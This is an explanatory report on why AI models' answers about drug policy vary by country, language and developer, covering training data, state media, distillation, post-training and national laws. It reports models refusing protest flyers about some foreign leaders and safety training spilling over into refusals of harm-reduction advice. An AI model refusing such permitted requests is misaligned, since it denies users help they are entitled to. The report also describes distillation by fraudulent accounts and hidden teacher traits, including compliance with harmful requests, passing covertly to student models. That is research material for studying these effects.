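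OLMo 3 is the only one of the three models with public data and saved versions (checkpoints) from every stage, so Ceron and colleagues could follow its stances through training. The stances kept the same direction from the base model to the finished assistant and changed only in strength. Their correlation with the training text was about 0.91 for the base model, 0.96 after training on example replies, and 0.93 after training on ranked pairs. Base models follow instructions poorly and answer inconsistently, which may account for some of the increase. Still, the pattern suggests that post-training on ordinary data mostly strengthens a lean that pretraining has already produced.

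The eight policies do not include drug policy. The closest is law and order, which the researchers define as policing, criminal justice, public safety and surveillance. It had the weakest stance in both the text and the models. Their classifier was also least precise on this policy, where about 69% of the documents it marked as taking a side actually did.

Text with a weak average can still favour one side on drugs. A corpus that opposes surveillance, favours long sentences for violence and supports legal cannabis could score near zero. Drug questions also belong partly to the liberal-society category, as in the scoring of the EU and I questionnaire. The text leans strongly towards a liberal society, so that category predicts support for legal cannabis, while the category with the weak average predicts very little.

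If a model learns no firm general view of policing and punishment, its answer to a drug question probably depends more on text about that drug, on the question's wording, or on post-training. Only the dataset of ranked pairs used in OLMo's post-training had a significantly stronger stance on law and order than the pretraining text.

### Changing the text and watching the answers

To test whether text causes a model's opinions rather than just correlating with them, researchers can train copies of one model on different text and compare them. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models released before ChatGPT. They continued pretraining separate copies of each model on six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites, and the same three categories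 from Reddit. They then scored the copies on the Political Compass test.

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (mildly authoritarian) to −3.03 (mildly libertarian). Most shifts were small, and training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, compared with 0.64 for news. If the same holds for drug-policy questions, a country's online forums could affect a model's answers more than its newspapers do. The test includes the proposition on marijuana possession, but the paper gives no separate result for it.

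In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the training text while holding its subject matter constant. They fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the same 52,304 encyclopedia entries, taken either from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, which xAI generates with its Grok model. Simulated left-wing and right-wing users then argued with each version about the 62 Political Compass propositions, and other models recorded how often the version accepted their arguments.

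After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. For the larger model, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 0.1. Both versions were trained on entries about the same topics, so the difference must have come from how the entries were written. Two countries' encyclopedias can therefore both have a long article on cannabis and still lead a model to different attitudes. However, the experiment measured openness to arguments, and a model can accept an argument without changing its stance.

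*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of national differences. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. All three kinds of text had some effect, but the scripted news had the strongest.

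The training also changed answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with simplified Chinese. Chinese and Japanese both write cannabis as 大麻, so a model's answer to a Japanese question about it could draw partly on Chinese text, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the answer to Japanese attitudes.

In all these experiments, researchers trained the model on a concentrated set of new text after its original pretraining. In the Chinese experiment, the slant remained after standard post-training in English. But the same articles scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining might have much less effect. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their procedure resembles the training of commercial models.

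### How much state media the corpora contain

Chinese state media makes up a noticeable part of the Chinese-language text that developers can download. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open corpus, for documents that share long runs of words with government-scripted articles or with an official study app. They found 3.1 million such documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

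Li and colleagues found that state media made up only 0.2% of Chinese web pages in FineWeb's multilingual edition. They counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues, whose figure was 1.64%, also counted copies elsewhere. This difference can explain the gap, because only 12% of the copied text that Waight and colleagues found was on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. Filtering a corpus by web address would therefore miss most of this text.

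The share varies enormously by language:

| Language | Share of pages from state media outlets |
|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% |

State media includes independent public broadcasters, such as the one behind Norway's text, and government-controlled outlets, which supply much of the Uyghur and Belarusian text. In English, state media of all kinds makes up less than 1% of each crawl, but the government-controlled share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because many independent publishers started blocking the programs that collect web pages. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, but 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

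State media will affect answers about drug policy only if it covers drugs consistently. In CulturaX, documents about football and the weather matched state media at about the ordinary rate, far less often than documents about party leaders. Answers seem to follow the same pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about China in both languages, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance. Chinese state media may therefore have no effect on answers about whether Canada should keep cannabis legal, unless text from official anti-drug campaigns is also common in the corpus. Searching CulturaX for state-scripted text that contains 禁毒 ("drug control") would be an easy way to check.

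The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation, and the countries differ in many other ways.

A smaller part of the study, on vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, suggests that official health information can also shape models' answers. Health ministries publish warnings about drugs too. If models learn from these in the same way, they might describe Japan's drug penalties more accurately when asked in Japanese, which is different from supporting those penalties.

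State media can also influence an answer without being in the training data. Li and colleagues had models look up state media before answering questions about disputed territories, and the answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the models had retrieved. A country's official drug news could influence chatbots with web search in the same way.

### Why models from different countries may agree

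Developers often draw on the same web pages. Ceron and colleagues list FineWeb or collections derived from it among the training data of American models, Switzerland's Apertus and the European Union's EuroLLM. Developers who use different datasets may still get similar text. RefinedWeb, made for a model from Abu Dhabi, and the Pile, made by EleutherAI, had nearly identical patterns of stance (a correlation of 0.997). This is good evidence that English web text gives models from different countries the same political lean. The evidence doesn't cover Chinese models, because the researchers could not inspect the data behind Qwen or DeepSeek.

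Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, would also make models alike. Haslett and colleagues suggested it as one reason Chinese models answer surveys like Americans. If an American model's answers favor legal cannabis, a Chinese model trained on those answers might favor it too, even if its developer never collected American text about drugs.

There is some evidence that companies train their models on the outputs of competing models. *Extracting alignment data in open models* states that practitioners were already doing this with strong competitors' models in 2025. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method.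 Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, describes the accusation as part of a long dispute over what counts as normal practice.

The accusation concerned an attempt to copy abilities of Claude's that might be useful in a rival product. Any opinions about drugs copied along with them would be a by-product, which experiments suggest is possible. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes teacher models trained to hold particular value preferences. The researchers then trained three student models on the teachers' answers to ordinary tasks. The training material contained no opinion questions, yet all three students moved towards their teachers' preferences on average.

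*Imprinting* (2026) used an even stricter design, with teacher models that differed in how willing they were to comply with harmful requests. The students' behaviour could shift even when they were trained only on the teachers' correct answers to science and mathematics questions. A Chinese model could therefore become more or less willing to discuss drug use because its developer trained it on an American model's solutions to physics problems.

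*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a teacher model's hidden traits become easier to detect in a student as the amount of generated data grows, but that transfer is noisier when the two models come from different families, as they do when a Chinese company copies Claude. In Opper's polls, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one of six models to vote for legalising all drugs, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 voted against. This is weak evidence against simple copying, because it compares only one answer from each model and Moonshot may not have used that version of Claude.

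Distillation from Claude also can't fully explain why American and Chinese models are similar. Anthropic's accusation did not include Alibaba, yet Alibaba's Qwen models wrote much like American ones across the 212 issues in IssueBench. Similarity alone does not prove copying. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions, and noted that some convergence is statistically expected.

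### What outsiders can test

Most leading developers don't publish their training corpora, so nobody outside these companies can count the texts about drugs that GPT, Claude or Gemini were trained on. Direct comparisons of training text and answers come from open models, which are usually smaller and may be trained on a different mix of languages.

Researchers can sometimes show that a closed model was trained on a particular kind of text. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The same test with phrases from Japanese police leaflets or American legalisation campaigns could show whether a model was trained on such text, but not how much of the training data that text made up or whether it changed the model's stance.

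Open corpora would allow a more direct test. A researcher could collect the Japanese and English passages about cannabis in FineWeb, measure the stance of each set, and translate both into one language. The researcher could then train two copies of the same open model, one on each set, with equal amounts of text. If the copies disagreed about legal cannabis, the difference would have to come from what Japanese and English writers say about it, because the language, model and developer would be the same.

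## Evidence from post-training, company policies and national rules

A developer can also change a model's answers about drugs after pretraining, through post-training, instructions or filters. Chalkidis and Brandl found with Llama 2 that instructions alone can determine whether a model gives an opinion.

A developer can also adjust a model while it runs. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that shifting models' activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt) reliably moved their Political Compass answers towards other ideological positions in several languages. But companies mostly shape their models through post-training, and researchers have tested its effect on political answers more directly.

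### Preference training in one language

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested whether changing a model's political answers in English also changes them in other languages. They used the 239 statements from European voting questionnaires that also appear in Ceron and colleagues' study of training data. They put 72 wordings of each statement to 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and collected 30 answers to each wording, or 516,240 answers per model and language. They then kept the six models whose answers were reasonably stable, which meant, for example, that an answer reversed when the statement was negated.

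Before any extra training, the models' overall left-right position in other languages did not differ significantly from their position in English, although surveys show that average political views vary considerably between European countries. Answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than answers in English did. Spanish answers were slightly less supportive of law and order, the category closest to drug policy, but the difference was not significant. Law and order was the only category on which some models leaned left and others right.

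The results might have agreed across languages because the models apply the same associations in every language, or because separate associations happened to match. To find out which, the researchers trained two of the models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, on political preferences in English and then tested them again in all five languages.

They used a method called direct preference optimisation. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives an answer and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. Training lowers this loss:

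L = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, than under the original model.

Suppose the original model gives "agree" a probability of 70% and "disagree" 30% when asked whether people should go to prison for possessing cannabis, and the developer prefers "disagree". At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training brings both answers to 50%, the loss falls to 0.652. The developer doesn't have to explain the preference or show the model any new text about drugs.

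The political preferences came from English-language party manifestos from seven countries, including the United States, Britain and South Africa. The researchers took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning sentences and presented each with the answer options in both orders, which gave 20,000 examples. For the left-leaning model, they marked agreement as the preferred answer to left-leaning sentences and disagreement as the preferred answer to right-leaning ones. They did the reverse for the right-leaning model, so both models were trained to agree and disagree equally often.

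The answers shifted in all five languages, and the shift was much larger towards the right because the models had started on the left. The paper plots the size of the shift in each language but doesn't give the numbers. It reports that after training, Phi-3.5's answers did not differ significantly between languages in any of the eight policy categories, while Llama 3.1's differed significantly on the welfare state when the model had been trained towards the right.

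The training did affect the languages unequally in another way, because more answers became unusable outside English. These are the shares of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed:

| Language | Six original models | Four retrained versions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| French | 98.1% | 86.5% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% |

The columns cover different sets of models, so training may not explain the whole drop. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the retrained models sometimes refused, gave mixed answers or replied in English. Researchers who counted all these responses as neutral could mistake a side effect of retraining for a difference in opinion between languages.

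The experiment is good evidence that post-training can change political answers, because the researchers varied nothing else. It's less certain how far the change extends beyond questionnaires, since the training examples used the same question templates as the test. The researchers partly checked this by asking for short opinion pieces on subjects such as rehabilitation versus punitive justice. On nearly every issue, the versions trained towards the left wrote the most left-leaning pieces, and the versions trained towards the right wrote the least left-leaning ones.

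They report no separate result for drugs. If drug policy behaves like the other topics, a company that trains its model in English to favour decriminalisation would also change the answers its French and Italian users get. Post-training would then create differences between developers, while each model's answers would stay similar across languages. But comparisons of American and Chinese models have mostly found small gaps between developers and larger ones between languages. Preference training in English therefore probably does not cause most of the language gaps, but it could still explain gaps between developers on particular subjects.

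That argument is weaker for Chinese and Japanese, because Weeber and colleagues tested only widely spoken Western languages. They also used fairly small or old models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want on contested questions

Companies publish some of their aims for post-training. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 revision has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

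None of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec settles whether a drug should be legal, and two of them could lead to different answers. Supporting human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves, which suggests giving a user the best case on each side. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes following relevant social and professional norms. If a Japanese user asks for the case for legal cannabis, a model might treat Japanese disapproval as a relevant norm and soften the argument.

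The revision also affects how models treat the law. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that the new version puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" when describing the highest-priority rules, which developers and users can't override. Which drug laws apply depends on where the user is. For example, a model can direct someone to a lawful cannabis shop in Toronto but not in Tokyo. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in practice, so the revision may not have changed answers about drugs much.

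Anthropic says that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and in November 2025 it published a test of this, *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political sides. A pair about cannabis could ask for one persuasive essay for legalisation and one against it. A model does well if it helps with both equally willingly and thoroughly. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had a Claude model grade the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

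A high score on Anthropic's test doesn't show that a model is neutral on drug policy. A model could write excellent essays for both sides and still open with the case for legalisation whenever someone asks a neutral question. Anthropic also designed the test around American politics. In a country where every major party supports prohibition, a test built from party positions might have no pair of prompts about cannabis.

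*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard that would also apply to neutral questions. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the same percentage of each side should approve. By this standard, an answer about cannabis that satisfies 70% of both supporters and opponents is neutral, but one that satisfies 90% of supporters and 50% of opponents is not, even though the average is the same. Applying the standard requires asking real people, and Canadians and Japanese people might approve of different answers.

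### Help with drugs and debate about drug law

Most company rules on drugs cover help with getting, making or using them, rather than arguments about drug law. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec treats the two separately. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that one part of the document lists every reason its models should refuse a request, mainly to avoid facilitating harm. It also commits the company to letting people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". Under those rules, a model should refuse to explain how to make methamphetamine but should discuss whether possessing it ought to be a crime.

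Some requests fall between the two:

| Request | What the user wants |
|---|---|
| "Where can I buy MDMA tonight?" | Help with obtaining a drug |
| "How do I test a pill for fentanyl?" | Harm reduction |
| "Is possession a crime in Portugal?" | A fact about the law |
| "Should Portugal legalise MDMA?" | A debate about policy |

A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and it can learn the wrong rule. If most prompts about MDMA in its safety training end in refusals, the word itself may make a refusal more likely, even when the question is about policy. The model is probably more likely to wrongly refuse advice on drug checking than a debate about the law, because a user who asks about drug checking does intend to take the drug or help someone who will.

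This spillover could easily be mistaken for a national difference. Suppose one company trains its model to refuse any question about using drugs, and another lets its model give advice on safer use. The two models might express support for the same laws but respond differently to a question about supervised injection rooms. A researcher who scored refusals as opposition would then conclude that the first company's model opposes harm reduction.

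Outright refusals to debate drug law seem to be rare. The eight American and Chinese models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested in 2026 answered the cannabis question all 240 times. Training models to refuse drug requests could still affect their answers about drug law in subtler ways, such as longer health warnings that leave less room for arguments for legalisation. A researcher could detect this by training two copies of an open model, only one of them to refuse drug requests, and comparing their answers about drug law.

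### Whether drug-promotion laws bind chatbots

China regulates chatbots directly through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the country's image or is otherwise prohibited by Chinese law. They do not name drugs, but the ban on illegal content covers some drug information, because China's Criminal Law punishes publishing information about making or selling drugs and its Anti-Drug Law forbids unlawfully teaching people how to make them. The Measures give providers the legal responsibilities of a content producer, so a Chinese company can't easily avoid responsibility if its chatbot gives out such information.

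None of these provisions clearly forbids a model from arguing that cannabis should be legal in Canada. The ban on harming the national image is much more likely to affect an answer about China's part in the fentanyl trade, one of the subjects on which Lim and Röttger found that American and Chinese models differed most. A call to abolish China's own drug laws falls between these cases, and a cautious company might well train its model to avoid making one.

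The Measures also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop the model from producing it and to correct the problem, for which they suggest further training. Under a technical document that accompanied the rules in 2024, a model should refuse, in testing, at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer and at most 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company under these rules has a reason to train its model to give approved answers on political subjects instead of refusing. That would fit the low refusal rates and favourable answers of Qwen and DeepSeek on Chinese politics.

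The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a Chinese model that someone downloads and runs in Canada, but if a company releases the same version everywhere, users abroad will also get the effects of the training it did for Chinese regulators.

Russian law comes closer to restricting the debate itself. Article 46 of the 1998 federal law on narcotic drugs bans drug "propaganda", which includes spreading information about how to make, use or obtain drugs and promoting the advantages of particular drugs. The ban applies to companies and online publication, so it seems broad enough to cover a Russian chatbot provider. How courts would treat model-generated text is less certain, because the ban concerns activity aimed at spreading such information, and a provider could argue that it had no such aim.

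Russian courts have applied the ban to harm reduction. In 2018 one fined the Andrey Rylkov Foundation, a Moscow charity, 800,000 roubles for an article about reducing the risks of synthetic stimulants. Saying that cannabis is less harmful than alcohol, a standard argument for legalisation, might also count as promoting a drug's advantages. Nobody appears to have tested whether Russian models avoid this argument.

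American developers face no comparable ban at home, where the constitution protects arguments for legalising drugs. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). The proposal concerns factual questions, such as how many people die from fentanyl. It wouldn't cover whether a model should take a side on legalisation, or which side.

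### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows that ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI differ widely in applying foreign speech restrictions to users elsewhere. In one result, reported in the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one against the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or China's leader.

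The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. In March 2026, it sent every model seven requests in English about each target, and sent each request five times. Excluding technical failures, it collected 13,524 replies.

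Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones, but the average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
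| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board sent every request from Australia, so the models weren't responding to a user in Thailand or China. Every request was in English, and the Board had switched off the cloud companies' optional content filters. The cause must therefore lie mostly in the models' pretraining, post-training or both.

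The differences between models suggest that post-training matters a great deal. If ordinary web text were enough to make a model protect the Thai king, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash should have refused at least occasionally. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company, which probably trained them on similar text, yet only Pro refused. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause, but that weak associations from training data may explain some of the differences, and post-training may explain the more consistent behaviour.

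The two stages may well work together. Post-training could teach a model to avoid risky political requests in general, while pretraining teaches it to associate Thailand with danger. The refusals about Taiwan fit this explanation. Taiwan doesn't punish criticism of its leaders, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model seems to have reacted to Taiwan as a sensitive subject rather than to a local speech law.

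The models' own explanations are weak evidence of why their answers differ. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which could mean that the law influenced its training or only that its training data described the law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it doesn't make protest flyers about any political leader, but it made all five requested about Trump.

The Board also asked for opinions, such as whether there were good reasons to join a protest. Models refused these requests 41% of the time for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. The word "risk" appeared in the reasoning behind 57% of those answers, compared with 12% of similar answers about the permissive places. A model might therefore advise someone not to campaign for legal cannabis in Singapore because campaigning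 there could be dangerous, without opposing legal cannabis itself, and a researcher who recorded only the advice would get the model's stance wrong.

None of the requests concerned drugs, and most questions about drug policy don't ask a model to attack a leader. The results apply most directly to requests such as a flyer against Thailand's drug laws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, but that score didn't predict its behaviour here because the test compares the two sides of American politics, while the Board compared countries.

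### Should answers adapt to the country?

Companies can influence how much a model's answers change with the country, so they have to decide how much the answers should change. Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, argues in *An Export We Don't Want* that models should not reflect the speech restrictions of repressive governments, because doing so ends up limiting everyone's expression. On drugs, this would mean that someone in London campaigning against Singapore's executions for trafficking should get as much help as someone campaigning against a British law.

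There is also a good case for adapting answers to the user's country. Advice to use a supervised injection site can help a person who injects heroin in Vancouver, but it is useless to someone in Tokyo. Medical researchers have had a similar argument about health questions. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) reviews that argument and reports a survey of 348 professionals in medicine, language technology and anthropology. Respondents chose whether the answer to a medical question should rest on current science, whatever language the question is in, or reflect the medical approaches of the culture in which people use that language.

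| Medical professionals in | Favoured adaptation | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 57% | 53 |
| Spain | 47% | 57 |
| Germany | 35% | 60 |

The gap between the American and German respondents is statistically significant. But only the German result differs significantly from an even split, so the survey doesn't show that most American medical professionals favour adaptation. Anthropologists favoured it by at least 75% in all three countries. Bui and colleagues also had 11 models answer as members of these professions. When playing medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84% of the time, compared with 54% for the real ones, and did not reproduce the differences between countries. A company therefore can't settle the question by asking its own model what doctors in each country would want.

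Supporters of consistency worry that adaptation will give some users worse care. One study in the review found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental health in Chinese than in English, and underestimated the severity of depression. If the same happened with addiction, a Chinese speaker might get more blame and less help, which cultural adaptation would hardly justify.

Supporters of adaptation point to the opposite mistake, in which developers treat American practice as correct everywhere. When researchers used a standard test to grade a health chatbot for women in India, suitable breastfeeding advice lost marks because it didn't mention US federal law. A model could make the same mistake on drug policy by telling a user in Japan about the rights of medical cannabis patients in California.

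Bui and colleagues conclude that neither side has shown that its approach helps users more. They also note that no test separates the medical facts that should stay the same from the guidance that may vary. For drugs, part of that division is easy, because the dose of fentanyl that can kill someone is the same in every country while the penalty for possessing it varies. But the survey's options concern language, and a model that adapted to language alone could describe the wrong country's law to a Spanish speaker.

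Opinions about drug policy are harder to divide this way. If a model follows majority opinion in each country, supporting legal cannabis in Canada and opposing it in Japan, it gives Japanese reformers less help than Canadian ones. If it takes the same position everywhere, it may spread the views of the company's staff and raters to countries that had no part in forming them. Declining to take a position partly avoids these problems, but the model must still select and order the arguments it presents.

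The Oversight Board's approach to political speech is to follow international human rights law instead of local law. That standard gives less guidance on drugs. UN human rights bodies oppose the death penalty for drug offences, which would support criticism of Singapore for executing traffickers. But the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which most countries have joined, requires governments to limit drugs such as cannabis and heroin to medical and scientific use. A model that followed international law would therefore also have to criticise Canada for legalising cannabis.

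## Why a difference is hard to trace to one cause

To change how its model's answers about drugs vary between countries, a company would first need to know why they vary. Comparing finished models rarely shows the cause, because switching the developer or the prompt language, though easy, changes several possible causes at once.

### Several causes behind one comparison

A gap between an American and a Chinese model's answers reflects everything that differs between the two products, including training text, filtering, raters, national law and each company's instructions. Some differences, such as model size, have nothing to do with either country.

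Switching the prompt from English to Chinese can also change the answer for several reasons. The model may associate Chinese with different opinions, the translation may make a policy sound harsher, or a model with weak Chinese may misread the question. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly separated these effects in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* by adding a third language. They asked about disputes between the United States and China and scored the answers from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US). Asking in Chinese instead of English moved the average 0.84 towards China, but asking in Portuguese moved it only 0.12. A general weakness outside English therefore explains little of the shift. The rest could come from Chinese training text, post-training in Chinese or the translation.

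Subtraction can't separate a cultural prior from training data and post-training. A base model might learn from its data that Japanese writers mostly disapprove of cannabis. A user who asks in Japanese may then see no sign of this disapproval if post-training rewards balanced replies, but may see a lot of it if post-training rewards replies that suit the reader. When a difference appears only with both the data and the post-training, removing either one removes the whole difference, so it can't sensibly be divided into a percentage for each.

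Researchers sometimes infer a cause from models' answers alone. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) found that answers to Political Compass propositions varied across more than 30 languages, and concluded that models "internalize language-specific priors during training". They may be right, but faulty translation would produce the same pattern. They used a benchmark from Helwe and colleagues, who had found that the models they tested answered "strongly disagree" to every proposition in Thai.

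### Out-of-date knowledge

Two models can also disagree about a drug policy because one was trained on older information. A model whose training text ends in 2023 would treat decriminalisation in Oregon and British Columbia as still in force, while a newer model's training text may report that both governments gave it up. If the newer model is Chinese and less supportive of decriminalisation, a researcher could easily attribute the difference to the model's country of origin when it comes from the age of the training text. Answers could differ between languages for a similar reason, since English text probably covered these reversals in much more detail than Japanese text.

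To test whether a difference comes from the models' knowledge of the law, researchers can ask each model factual questions in a separate conversation, such as whether possessing two grams of cocaine is currently a crime in British Columbia. They can then repeat the policy question with a short, dated summary of the law in the prompt. If the gap between the models closes, knowledge of the law was probably the cause. The summary should describe only the law, because a sentence about why British Columbia ended its pilot would also be an argument against decriminalisation. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) similarly argues that attributing differences to training data requires evidence from the text itself or tests of models' knowledge of a country's politics.

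### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An American model, A, and a Chinese model, B, answer many times whether possessing drugs for personal use should stop being a crime. These are the shares of answers that support decriminalisation:

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% |

Support is 30 points lower for model B in Chinese than for model A in English. Switching from English to Chinese accounts for 20 of those points with either model, and switching from A to B accounts for the other 10 in either language.

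The split is unambiguous only because the language affects both models equally. If B's support in Chinese were 30%, the total gap would be 40 points. If we changed the language first, we would attribute 20 points to each factor, but if we changed the model first, we would attribute 10 points to the model and 30 to the language. Neither order is wrong, because 10 of the points come from the combination of B with Chinese.

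Now suppose that, in English, the base version of A supports decriminalisation 62% of the time and the base version of B 58%. Then 4 of the 10 points between the finished models were there before post-training, and post-training added the other 6 by raising A's support by 8 points and B's by 2. The Chinese company's post-training therefore made its model slightly more favourable to decriminalisation, though someone who saw only the finished models might guess that it did the opposite.

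Each of these differences could still have several causes. The 4 points could come from the mix of languages in the training text, from filtering, from the age of the text or from the size of the models. The 6 points could come from example replies, from raters' preferences or from safety training on requests for drugs, possibly without either company intending it. The 20 points for language combine the effects of translation, skill and learned associations. Nobody in the example asked the base models in Chinese, so we also can't say whether those 20 points existed before post-training.

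### What base models can and can't show

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made this kind of comparison with seven open models, each in a base and a post-trained version. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and measured which country each model rated as more justified. A score of 0 means no preference for or against China, and each added point multiplies the odds in China's favour by about 2.7. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 and the post-trained version scored +2.91, which means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved three of the four Chinese models towards China and all three Western models away from it.

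That is good evidence that post-training can create a large national difference, at least in Qwen, but the study doesn't fully support the claim in its title. If post-training moved models in random directions, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. A multiple-choice test may also miss preferences that a base model already has. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score means very little. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may sometimes reveal a preference instead of creating one. The format also affected post-trained models. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning before answering, its score fell to +0.84, and it chose China about as often as the other country.

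Ceron and colleagues found a different pattern in OLMo 3, whose policy stances kept the same direction from the base model to the finished assistant. Their result is compatible with Bladon and Bent's because they studied domestic policy, while Bladon and Bent studied preferences between countries. Answers about drug policy might follow either pattern. A question that blames China for fentanyl resembles Bladon and Bent's incidents, while a question about licensed cannabis shops is much closer to the policies that Ceron and colleagues studied.

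### How many answers a comparison needs

If two models each give n independent yes-or-no answers, and each says yes about half the time, the margin of error on the difference between them is

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

With 40 answers from each model, the measured difference will fall within about 22 points of the true one in 95% of comparisons, so the 10-point gap between models A and B could easily be chance. Narrowing that margin to 5 points requires about 770 answers from each model.

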